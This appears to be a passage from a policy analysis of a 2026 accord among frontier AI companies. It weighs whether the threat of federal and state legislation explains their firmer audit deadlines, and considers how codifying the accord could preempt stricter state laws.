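The threat of legislation seems to have risen in November. Ten days after the midterms, Londono wrote in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that he saw an appetite among members of the new Congress for what he considered heavy-handed AI regulation. Three weeks later, the companies accepted deadlines. This order of events fits Segerson and Miceli's bargaining model, in which an industry is willing to promise more when a law is more likely.

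However, Londono also pointed out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. If the chance that Congress passes a strict bill doubled from 20% to 40%, and such a bill had a one in ten chance of surviving a veto, the chance of a law would rise only from 2% to 4%. A company that cared only about the next two years would have little reason to offer much in return.

The states may have been a more serious threat than Congress. Illinois law will require large developers to have independent audits from 2028, so hiring an auditor in 2026 partly brings forward a cost they already expected. California had sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack. A company facing such a suit may want evidence of careful oversight to show a court, whether or not Congress acts.

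Several other explanations also fit the firmer promises. The September accord had no dates and needed them to mean anything. The task force had to show results within its 120 days, which would end in about mid-February. The companies' own accidents gave them reasons to improve their controls, and three of their leaders had called for independent testing in July, well before the election. Firmer promises after a rise in the threat are therefore consistent with the bargaining model but weak evidence for it.

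The companies' behaviour in 2027 should be more informative. If the new Congress makes no progress on legislation and the audits then stall, Glachant's account of promises that depend on a continuing threat will look more plausible. If the companies continue the audits, they may have wanted them for their own reasons.

### How the accord could still affect a federal law

By early December, Congress appeared to have passed none of the pending frontier safety bills. The accord could still delay them, because undecided legislators now have a respectable reason to wait for the first audits. Schatz had wanted Congress to take up the subject in the session between the election and January. The second set of deadlines falls after that session, and an audit with no completion date could justify waiting much longer.

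Congress could also weaken the existing rules by codifying the accord's four steps, as the signatories suggested, and preempting state frontier laws in the same act. Smaller developers and companies that had not signed might face new duties, but the signatories would mostly have to do what they had already promised. They could also be freed from duties they never volunteered for, such as California's requirements to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents. Supporters could truthfully call the act the first binding federal safety law for frontier AI, even if it required less of the largest developers than the state laws it replaced.
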